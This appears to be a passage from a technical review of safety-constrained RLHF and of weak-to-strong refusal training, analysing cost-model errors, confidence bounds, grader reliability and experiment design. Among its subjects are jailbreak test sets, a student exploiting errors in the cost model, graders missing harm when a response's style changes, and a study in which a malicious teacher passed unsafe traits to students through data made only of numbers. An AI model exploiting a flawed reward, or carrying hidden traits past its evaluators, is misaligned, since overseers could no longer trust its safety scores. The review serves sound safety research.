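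Pan and colleagues then trained two assistants with reinforcement learning on these safety scores. The table gives the assistants' safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts:

| Assistant | Test | Corrupted labels, no correction | Corrected for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.794 |
| | DAN | 0.595 | 0.750 |
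| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.696 |
| | DAN | 0.463 | 0.575 |

Errors in the harm labels clearly carried over to the assistants. But the training used a single safety reward, with no limit on predicted harm. The researchers also did not measure helpfulness, so the safer assistants might simply have refused more. They trained no assistant on fully clean labels, so the total damage from the corruption is unknown.

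### Safe responses that score as harmful

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's cost model often flags safe text as unsafe because it reacts to words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, the cost model gave an unsafe score to a reply that warned that social engineering is dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it. Such an error would teach a student to avoid even naming the danger.

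They also scored a Safe RLHF assistant's responses to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of them as safe, and human experts agreed on 86. The paper's own cost model marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. By these figures, Safe RLHF's cost model recognized at most 12% of the safe responses.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the opposite result. In that study, a published Safe RLHF cost model scored 90.6% of a published Safe RLHF assistant's responses as safe. The prompts differed, but a gap this large could also come from a different cutoff or a reversed sign. The examples show that false alarms occur, but the 12% figure is weak evidence of how common they are.

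Pandit and colleagues offer two calculations to explain why the cost loss would penalize safe responses, but neither is sound. In the first, they note that $k$ responses to a prompt yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. They consider a safe response with a cost of −0.9 and another safe response that is slightly more harmful. They calculate that with five responses, the comparisons outweigh the labels and push the second response's cost up to 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero.

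However, the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes a sign term for both responses in every pair, so the sign terms grow as fast as the comparisons. Each comparison that pushes the second response's cost $C_2$ up comes with a sign term that pushes it down. If the safer response's cost is $C_1$, the two forces balance when

$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \quad \text{so} \quad C_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}C_1 = -0.45$$

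The second response stays on the safe side of zero however many responses there are. But the comparisons leave it closer to zero, where a small constant bias could move it to the unsafe side.

The second calculation concerns a pair that the cost model already ranks correctly, with a cost of −0.916 for the safe response and 2.609 for the unsafe one. Pandit and colleagues report a large loss anyway and conclude that training will push the model toward worse scores. Their printed losses don't follow from their formula:

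| Calculation | Comparison term alone | Full cost loss |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 11.736 | 12.212 |
| Recomputed from the printed formula | 3.55 | 3.96 |
| Recomputed with the more harmful response first | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The printed formula puts the safe response where Safe RLHF puts the more harmful one, so it penalizes the model for a correct ranking. In Safe RLHF's order, a correct ranking gives a small loss, and every term pushes the two costs further apart in the right direction. If real cost models overpenalize safe responses, the cause is probably the training data or what the model learned from particular words.

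### High-confidence limits

Even with an accurate cost model, an assistant that meets the limit on a sample of prompts may break it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this sampling error with a method called HC-RLHF:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set.
2. Train under a deliberately pessimistic limit, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must not exceed the threshold $\tau$.
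3. Score the finished assistant's responses to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Release the assistant only if the bound is within the threshold. Otherwise, report that the method found no solution.

With $m$ held-out prompts, the bound is

$$U = \text{mean} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\text{sd}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. Under the test's usual assumptions, the chance of releasing an assistant whose average cost exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$.

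Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small Qwen model and a $\delta$ of 0.1, and no released assistant broke the limit. Zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. In a single trial with a Llama model, Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 prompts, the HC-RLHF assistant won 55% and lost 30% of comparisons on helpfulness, and won 46% and lost 29% on harmlessness.

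The guarantee covers only the cost model's own scores. In the worked example, suppose 40% of the assistant's responses are harmful and the cost model misses a fifth of them. The true average cost is 0.20, well over the limit, but the cost model labels only 32% of responses as harmful, so the learned average is −0.04. With 4,000 held-out prompts and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the upper bound is about −0.01, so the assistant passes, and more prompts would make it even more certain to pass.

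A further problem is that HC-RLHF's cost model omits the sign terms and learns only from comparisons, so a cost of zero need not mark the border between safe and unsafe responses. For the same cost model, a threshold of −12 is stricter than one of −4, but neither corresponds to a known rate of harmful responses.

### Limits on the whole cost distribution

An average can hide a few very harmful responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD, which compares the assistant's whole range of costs with that of a reference model, usually the assistant before this training. Sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and let $Q(q)$ be the cost at position $q$, so that $Q(0.9)$ is a cost that 90% of responses do not exceed. The method then requires

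$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The integral adds up only the improvements at each position. The constraint therefore encourages, but does not guarantee, an assistant whose cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position. If the reference model's costs are −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the new assistant's are −4, −3, −2 and 5, the integral is 2.25, even though the worst response is much worse. RAD can also weight the positions, and putting more weight on the highest costs would reveal this problem.

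In experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, both on the familiar dataset and on HarmBench, and remained competitive on helpfulness.

Comparing costs with those of a reference model also helps when the cost model is weak, because a constant bias raises both sets of costs equally and cancels. The developer would no longer need to set the zero point correctly, though the scale would matter again, since doubling every cost doubles the measured improvement. The comparison doesn't correct for harmful responses that the cost model misses, and neither does putting extra weight on high costs, because these responses get low costs. Harmless responses wrongly flagged as harmful get high costs, so the same weighting gives them more influence and could increase over-refusal.

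### Limits on each response

Peng and colleagues call the problem with averages "safety compensation". In their example, one response costs −10 and another costs 5. The average of −2.5 meets the limit although the second response is unsafe. Their method, rectified policy optimization or RePO, counts only costs above zero:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

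A very safe response can no longer offset a harmful one. In each batch, responses that the cost model scores as safe train the assistant only toward helpfulness, and the rest train it toward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The multiplier rises whenever any response in the batch has a positive cost, until it reaches a maximum, and it never falls.

| Starting model | Training | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
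|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on every measure here. The first safety column was scored by the same cost model that was used to train the RePO assistants, so it is useful to compare it with GPT-4's ratings in the second. Before training, the cost model rated about 20 points more responses as safe than GPT-4 did. After training, the gap was 23 to 24 points for RePO and 31 to 39 points for Safe RLHF. The gap would grow if optimization exposed errors in the cost model, but the growth does not prove that this happened, because GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts.

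In the worked example, RePO tolerates a small constant bias. Adding 0.5 to every cost leaves safe responses at −0.5, so they still go unpenalized, but adding 1.5 would make every response count as harmful. Random noise does more damage than it does under a limit on average cost, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes about 16% of responses with a true cost of −1 above zero, and training wrongly penalizes them. Harm that the cost model misses still goes unpenalized, so the student could move toward it.

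### Fixed penalties

Pandit and colleagues keep the limit on average cost but replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only when the average exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d,\, 0\big)$$

They write $d$ for the highest average cost allowed and prove that the best solution's average cost exceeds $d$ by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof works when rewards are never negative. But the theorem also allows rewards from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, and then $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

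They also replaced the cost model with a classifier that gave scores from 0 to 1, trained on 2,500 responses that people had labeled safe or unsafe. The strict labeling rule counted any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent, so even good advice about which household chemicals not to mix might count as unsafe.

The size of the penalty strongly affected the balance. When the multiplier varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With a fixed penalty of 30, every response scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. The theorem only establishes how large a penalty is enough to meet the limit, so it doesn't help a developer choose between these outcomes.

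In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new assistant beat Safe RLHF's on harmlessness in 677 cases and lost in 455. On helpfulness, it won 602 and lost 503. On 120 jailbreak prompts, the new cost model rated 106 of the new assistant's responses safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but that cost model had also been used to train the new assistant. The experiment changed the cost model and the penalty together, so it can't show which one helped.

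### Adjustment at inference

The remaining method leaves the assistant's parameters alone. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, choose among responses that a fixed model has already written. Their method, LARA, works as follows:

1. Take a small set of calibration prompts and sample several responses to each from the fixed model.
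2. Score every response with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Search for the multiplier $\lambda$ at which the expected cost just meets the limit.
4. For each new prompt, sample several responses and return the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

The search is quick because raising $\lambda$ can only lower the expected cost or leave it unchanged. The search in step 3 minimizes

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(R - \lambda C)/\beta}\right] + \lambda\tau$$

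The slope of this function at $\lambda$ is the limit $\tau$ minus the expected cost of the best assistant for that $\lambda$. If the slope is negative, the cost exceeds the limit and $\lambda$ has to rise. Repeatedly halving the search interval finds the $\lambda$ where the slope is zero.

For a Llama model with three billion parameters, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6. Lower values violated the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. In tests on 1,024 prompts, scored by separate reward and cost models, LARA gave the best balance of any method that leaves the model fixed, but Safe RLHF did better.

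GPT-4o mini's ratings were less encouraging, as its scores for LARA's helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed when the multiplier went from 0 to 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge merges the two goals into a general rating of quality, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Another possible explanation is that the selected responses differed in ways that affect learned costs more than actual harm.

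LARA would suit a developer who expects to find errors in the cost model. The developer can correct a constant bias by searching for a new $\lambda$, without retraining. Choosing among a few samples also gives the assistant less opportunity to exploit errors than thousands of training updates would, because the assistant can't drift toward a kind of response that the fixed model almost never writes. But LARA's cost model, like HC-RLHF's, has no sign terms to set the zero point.

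### From learned cost to actual harm

Some guarantees do refer to true cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) defines the limit in terms of an unknown true cost function and bounds how far a DPO-trained assistant can exceed it. The bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the responses the assistant might give. They also assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true costs, so that labeling errors are random. A weak labeler that consistently prefers refusals violates this assumption.

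A developer could extend HC-RLHF's safety test to cover the cost model's errors by adding a small number of gold labels. The developer would average the learned costs over all the held-out responses, measure the average error on a random sample with gold labels, and add the two. In the earlier example, the learned average was −0.04 and the true average was 0.20. The cost model underestimated 8% of all responses by three points each, for an average error of 0.24. With 200 gold labels, the corrected estimate would be 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the assistant would almost certainly fail the test, as it should. The 200 gold labels alone would give a standard error of about 0.10, so even a flawed cost model makes the estimate more precise.

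The gold labels have to cover the finished assistant's responses, because labels on the starting model's responses would miss any kind of harmful response that the assistant learned to favor during training.

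## Testing whether the student copied, shifted or improved the balance

Gold labels on a finished assistant's responses show how often it does harm, but not whether its balance came from the labeler, its own earlier training or the training procedure. Separating these causes requires comparison models, and no experiment described so far had all the models needed.

### Five models, one set of prompts

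The experimenter tests five models on the same prompts, say 500 harmless and 500 harmful ones:

1. The weak labeler
2. The strong student before training
3. The student after training on the weak labels
4. The same student after training on gold labels for the same pairs
5. The same student after training on shuffled labels

The untrained student is a necessary comparison because a large model may already discriminate better than its labeler. If the labeler has a K of 3.6 and the student has 4.7 both before and after training, the student beats its labeler but didn't improve by learning from it. The gold-trained student shows the effect of the pairs and the training method when the labels are right. If it becomes as cautious as the student trained on weak labels, the labeler's mistakes probably didn't cause that caution.

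Shuffling moves the labeler's verdicts at random between pairs. A labeler with R = 0.80 and S = 0.90 picks the refusal in 20% of harmless pairs and 90% of harmful ones, or 55% overall if the two kinds are equally common. After shuffling, the refusal is the preferred response in about 55% of both kinds. The student can still learn how often the labeler picks refusals, but not which requests to refuse. Labels from coin flips would remove the information about overall frequency too.

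Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, show why such controls matter. They used a system prompt to make a teacher malicious, then had it write only numbers. On a set of 300 prompts, students trained on 40,000 of these examples gave unsafe answers 33.7% of the time according to AI graders and 38.0% according to human graders. For control students, whose teacher had no such prompt, the figures were 2.0% and 3.3%. The training text never mentioned harm, so the researchers needed the matched control to attribute the unsafe answers to the teacher's disposition. With 10,000 examples, the AI graders' figure was 10.7%, so a small pilot can understate what a student will pick up from the full dataset.

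A model can strike a different balance as a judge than as an assistant, so the five models should also do the same task. For every prompt, each model can choose between a refusal and an answer. The experimenter can test the students' own replies separately.

### Student lean against labeler lean

With only one labeler, we may not be able to tell whether the student copied the labeler's balance or kept its own. For example, if the labeler and the untrained student both have a lean of −1, a trained student with a lean of −1 could have done either.

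The experimenter therefore repeats the training with a cautious, a middle and a permissive version of the labeler, keeping its K as steady as possible, and fits a line:

$$\text{lean}_{\text{student}} = a + b \cdot \text{lean}_{\text{labeler}}$$

Suppose the untrained student has a lean of −1. These invented results show what different outcomes would look like:

| Outcome | Labeler at −1.5 | Labeler at 0 | Labeler at 1.5 | Slope $b$ | Offset $a$ |
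|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Student's own prior decides | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Constant shift toward caution | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Partial copying | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A slope above 1 would mean that the student exaggerates its labeler's lean toward helpfulness or harmlessness, as the formula for weak-to-strong preference optimization predicts when $\gamma$ is low.

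This test could refute a prediction from the equations that Du and colleagues derived for a teacher's effect. In their model, the offset is the student's own lean before training, and the slope depends on the coupling. For a labeler with a K of 3.58 and a lean near zero, the slope is about 0.5 when the coupling is 1 and approaches 1 as the coupling grows. Plain copying would also give a slope of 1, but with no offset.

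Instructions are an easy way to set the labeler's lean. But in tests by Gupta and Tanwisuth, prompts that stressed refusing and prompts that stressed answering differed by only about one unit of lean on average, a narrow range for fitting a line. To widen the range, the experimenter can add a fixed bonus or penalty to the labeler's score for every refusal before the labeler picks a winner. This doesn't change which pairs the labeler scores as the strongest cases for refusing.

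### Why one point per model is not enough

The slope concerns lean. To show that the student improved, the experimenter has to compare whole trade-off curves.

If the student has a higher R and S than the labeler, it does better at that balance, but its curve could still fall below the labeler's elsewhere. If it has a higher S and a lower R, even a higher K is weak evidence of improvement, because real curves only roughly follow the shape that K assumes, as the refusal-token data showed.

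The assumed shape does have some further support. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, checked a second set of published results from an experiment that varied a refusal threshold, and K again stayed roughly constant. They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the shape:

$$|\text{logit}(R) + \text{logit}(S)| \le K_h$$

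$K_h$ measures how well a model's internal states separate harmless from harmful requests, and it sets an upper limit on $K$. It is the sum of the logarithms of two probability ratios, one for the internal state that most favors "harmless" over "harmful" and one for the state that most favors the reverse. A model's $K$ can be well below this limit, so a student whose $K$ rises during training may have learned to use distinctions it could already make. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels have this effect.

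An experimenter can trace a curve in two ways. The first is to keep the trained model fixed and vary only the threshold at which it refuses. A reward model or judge needs no special token for this, since a bonus for refusals has the same effect. The second is to vary the weight on each objective. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* describes a model that takes the weights as part of its prompt, and reports tests at eleven settings, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness in steps of 0.1. If each weight requires a new training run, though, the curve describes the training method and not any one student.

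The same threshold can mean different things in different models. *RISA* (2026), a study of refusal calibration, calibrated each model separately because of its threshold tests. Raising the threshold reduced over-refusal by at most three percentage points and could make the model less safe. It makes more sense to compare models at the same R than at the same threshold. On the invented curves used throughout, when R is 0.80, the labeler has an S of 0.90 and the improved student has an S of about 0.97.

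### Pareto dominance and hypervolume

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one. A student at R = 0.88 and S = 0.94 dominates a labeler at 0.80 and 0.90. If the student is instead at 0.70 and 0.94, neither model dominates the other.

Hypervolume summarizes a whole set of points. With two rates, it is the area of all the balances that at least one point matches or beats, measured from a reference point such as R = 0 and S = 0. Suppose the experimenter tests the labeler and student at three thresholds each:

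| Threshold | Labeler R | Labeler S | Student R | Student S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

For the labeler, the area is a strip 0.60 wide and 0.96 high, then one 0.20 wide and 0.90 high, then one 0.10 wide and 0.80 high:

$$0.60 \times 0.96 + 0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.836$$

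The student's area is 0.908, but the labeler's middle point alone would give 0.72. If the experimenter tested the student at three thresholds and the labeler at only one, the student would seem to improve even if it had learned nothing. A fair comparison requires the same number of points for both models, over a similar range.

Areas from different studies are rarely comparable. On PKU-SafeRLHF data, the mutual-information method had a hypervolume of 2.70, against 1.54 for the next-best method. However, the axes were normalized reward scores, and the same kind of reward model guided the training. The larger area therefore shows better control over those scores but doesn't measure R or S.

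### Sampling error and training runs

With $n_b$ harmless and $n_h$ harmful prompts, the standard error of K is approximately

$$\text{SE}(K) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_b\,R(1-R)} + \frac{1}{n_h\,S(1-S)}}$$

Lean has the same standard error, because independent errors add up in the same way whether one adds or subtracts the two logits. For the labeler at 0.80 and 0.90, with 500 prompts of each kind, it is

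$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{80} + \frac{1}{45}} \approx 0.19$$

The standard error is 0.23 for the student at 0.88 and 0.94. The student's and labeler's K values differ by 1.16, nearly four times the difference's standard error of 0.30, so the test is large enough to detect this improvement. Their leans differ by only 0.05, but the standard error of that difference is also 0.30, so the test can't rule out a modest shift of about half a unit in either direction.

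The standard error also grows as the rates approach 1. It is 0.64 for a student with both rates at 0.99, which is a reason to use harder prompts for strong students.

Because the student and the labeler answer the same prompts, the experimenter can measure the difference between them more precisely by counting the prompts on which they differ. Suppose the student answers 55 harmless prompts that the labeler refused, and refuses 15 that the labeler answered. R rises by eight percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6 points using this paired count and 2.3 points if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of how translating parts of a prompt affects refusals, reports a change involving Spanish that raised a Mistral model's refusal rate by 13.7 points, with 28 prompts changing in one direction and only 2 in the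 other. For the matching change in Chinese, the counts were 18 and 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs. The formula gives the precision of the measurement for one student, but the question is what this kind of training usually produces. If K varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference for a single run rises from 0.30 to 0.58, and the gap of 1.16 is then two standard errors instead of nearly four. Adding prompts does little to reduce this error, but averaging five runs lowers it to about 0.37.

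With five runs at each setting and labeler leans of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the slope's standard error is about 0.15. If the leans are only −0.5, 0 and 0.5, as they might be with instructions alone, the standard error rises to about 0.46, making it hard to distinguish partial copying from full copying. Errors in measuring the labeler's lean would also flatten the line, so a true slope of 1 would appear to be about 0.83.

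For each of three labelers, the test requires five training runs with weak labels and five with shuffled labels. Five more runs with gold labels bring the total to 35, which is feasible for small open models but expensive for large ones.

### How far to trust the graders

R and S are only as reliable as the grading of the responses, which researchers now mostly do with other models. Recent studies of these graders have reached conflicting results, partly because they tested the graders on very different material.

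Graders can agree very closely. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two graders had a kappa of 0.954 on refusals and 0.917 on unsafe answers. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude model graded responses from other companies' models and had a kappa of 0.86 with people on unsafe answers. A second grader agreed with Claude on 95.2% of responses, but their kappa was only 0.67. Nearly all the responses were safe, so two graders could agree on most of them without agreeing on which ones were unsafe.

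Agreement between graders depends heavily on the topic. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models grade the same responses and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but allows more than two graders. On whether a response was safe, alpha was 0.60 for violence, crime and similar subjects. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, no better than chance, even though the graders gave matching verdicts 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. If a test contained many requests like these, the choice of grader could largely determine S.

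*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It collected 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests, many of them produced by jailbreak attacks. On a balanced selection of these, four widely used graders did only slightly better than chance. For some types of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. However, people labeled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals, so the result shows that graders can be unreliable on difficult cases but doesn't estimate their accuracy on ordinary ones. Consistent with this, graders in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) handled clear refusals and redirections well but overrated the harm of empty replies, such as a promise of step-by-step instructions with no steps after it.

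Grading errors matter most when they affect the labeler and student differently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of responses could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose the labeler and student both have a true S of 0.80, but the grader misses 5% of the labeler's harmful responses and 29% of the student's because the student writes differently. Their measured rates are then 0.81 and 0.86. This adds about 0.35 to both the student's K and its lean, so the student would seem better and more cautious than the labeler even though their true S is the same.

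A grader related to the labeler may favor the labeler's student. If a cautious labeler also does the grading, it may mark useful advice about bleach as harmful and reward a student for copying its caution. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a similar favoritism. They trained students on replies written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. Their score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average from both judges in a pair. It reached 27.9% for Qwen students with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, but was −0.1% for Mistral students with GPT-4o and Llama. The requests were general, so the strength of the effect for refusals is unknown. Having an unrelated model regrade the same responses, and people regrade a sample, would reveal it.

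Phrase matching avoids favoritism but can misclassify an apologetic answer as a refusal. Researchers still use versions of it, such as the detector in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), which checks only how a response opens. Checking only the opening can also miss a real change. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with the malicious teacher, students began their responses to harmful requests with words like "Sorry" about as often as before, but their answers to open-ended questions became far less safe.

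The best protection is to have people grade a random sample from each of the five models without knowing which model wrote each response. The sample has to include responses that the automated grader passed as well as those it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most successful ranked last after the correction. This method accounts for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the grader missed.

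### Misleading summaries

When there is little gap to recover, PGR can change sign by chance. Suppose the labeler is right 85% of the time and the student 86%. If the gold-trained student scores 85.5%, PGR is 200%. If it scores 84.5%, PGR is −200%. With 1,000 prompts, a one-point difference is within sampling error. The experimenter can avoid this problem by reporting K and lean for every model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds another ratio, which divides the error of a student trained directly on a limited set of gold labels by the error of the student trained on weak labels. If the ratio is below 1, the gold labels would have been more useful for training the student than for training the labeler.

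Averages can hide shifts in opposite directions. In this invented case, half of the prompts concern chemistry and half concern fraud:

| | R | S | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler, either topic | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Student, chemistry | 0.65 | 0.98 | 3.27 |
| Student, fraud | 0.95 | 0.82 | −1.43 |
| Student, overall | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The student became much more cautious than its labeler about chemistry and much more permissive about fraud, but these shifts offset each other, so overall it appears to match the labeler exactly. Reporting each topic separately would show the shifts, but it requires a larger test. With ten topics and only 50 prompts of each kind per topic, the standard error of the labeler's lean on one topic is about 0.6.

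A student that has learned the quirks of one dataset can also score misleadingly well on prompts from the same source as its training data. Le and colleagues measured gains on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the order of those gains changed on unfamiliar data, so at least one test set should come from elsewhere. It should include harmless requests that look dangerous, along with harmful counterparts. A gain in K that disappears on this set reflects the student's fit to the dataset more than an improvement in its underlying judgment.

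### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that several training runs agree and that a grader unrelated to the labeler confirms the pattern.

| Observed pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Slope near 1, offset near 0, student on the labeler's curve | The student copied the balance |
| Slope near 0, lean the same as before training | The student's own prior decided |
| Slope between 0 and 1 | The student's lean partly followed the labeler's |
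| Slope near 1 with a constant offset | The balance shifted |
| The same offset after training on gold or shuffled labels | The pairs or the training method caused the shift, not the labeler's errors |
| Higher K at one threshold, but the full curves coincide | The student moved along the curve without improving |
| Student's curve above the labeler's and above its own earlier curve, with no such gain from shuffled labels | The student improved by learning from the weak labels |
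| Student's curve above the labeler's, but no higher than before training | The student was already better and learned no better discrimination |
| Curves cross | The student is better at some balances and worse at others |
| Overall lean unchanged, but opposite changes by topic | The student shifted on particular topics and did not copy |
| Gain only with a grader related to the labeler | Shared bias may explain the gain |
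| Gain only on prompts like the training data | The improvement is narrow |
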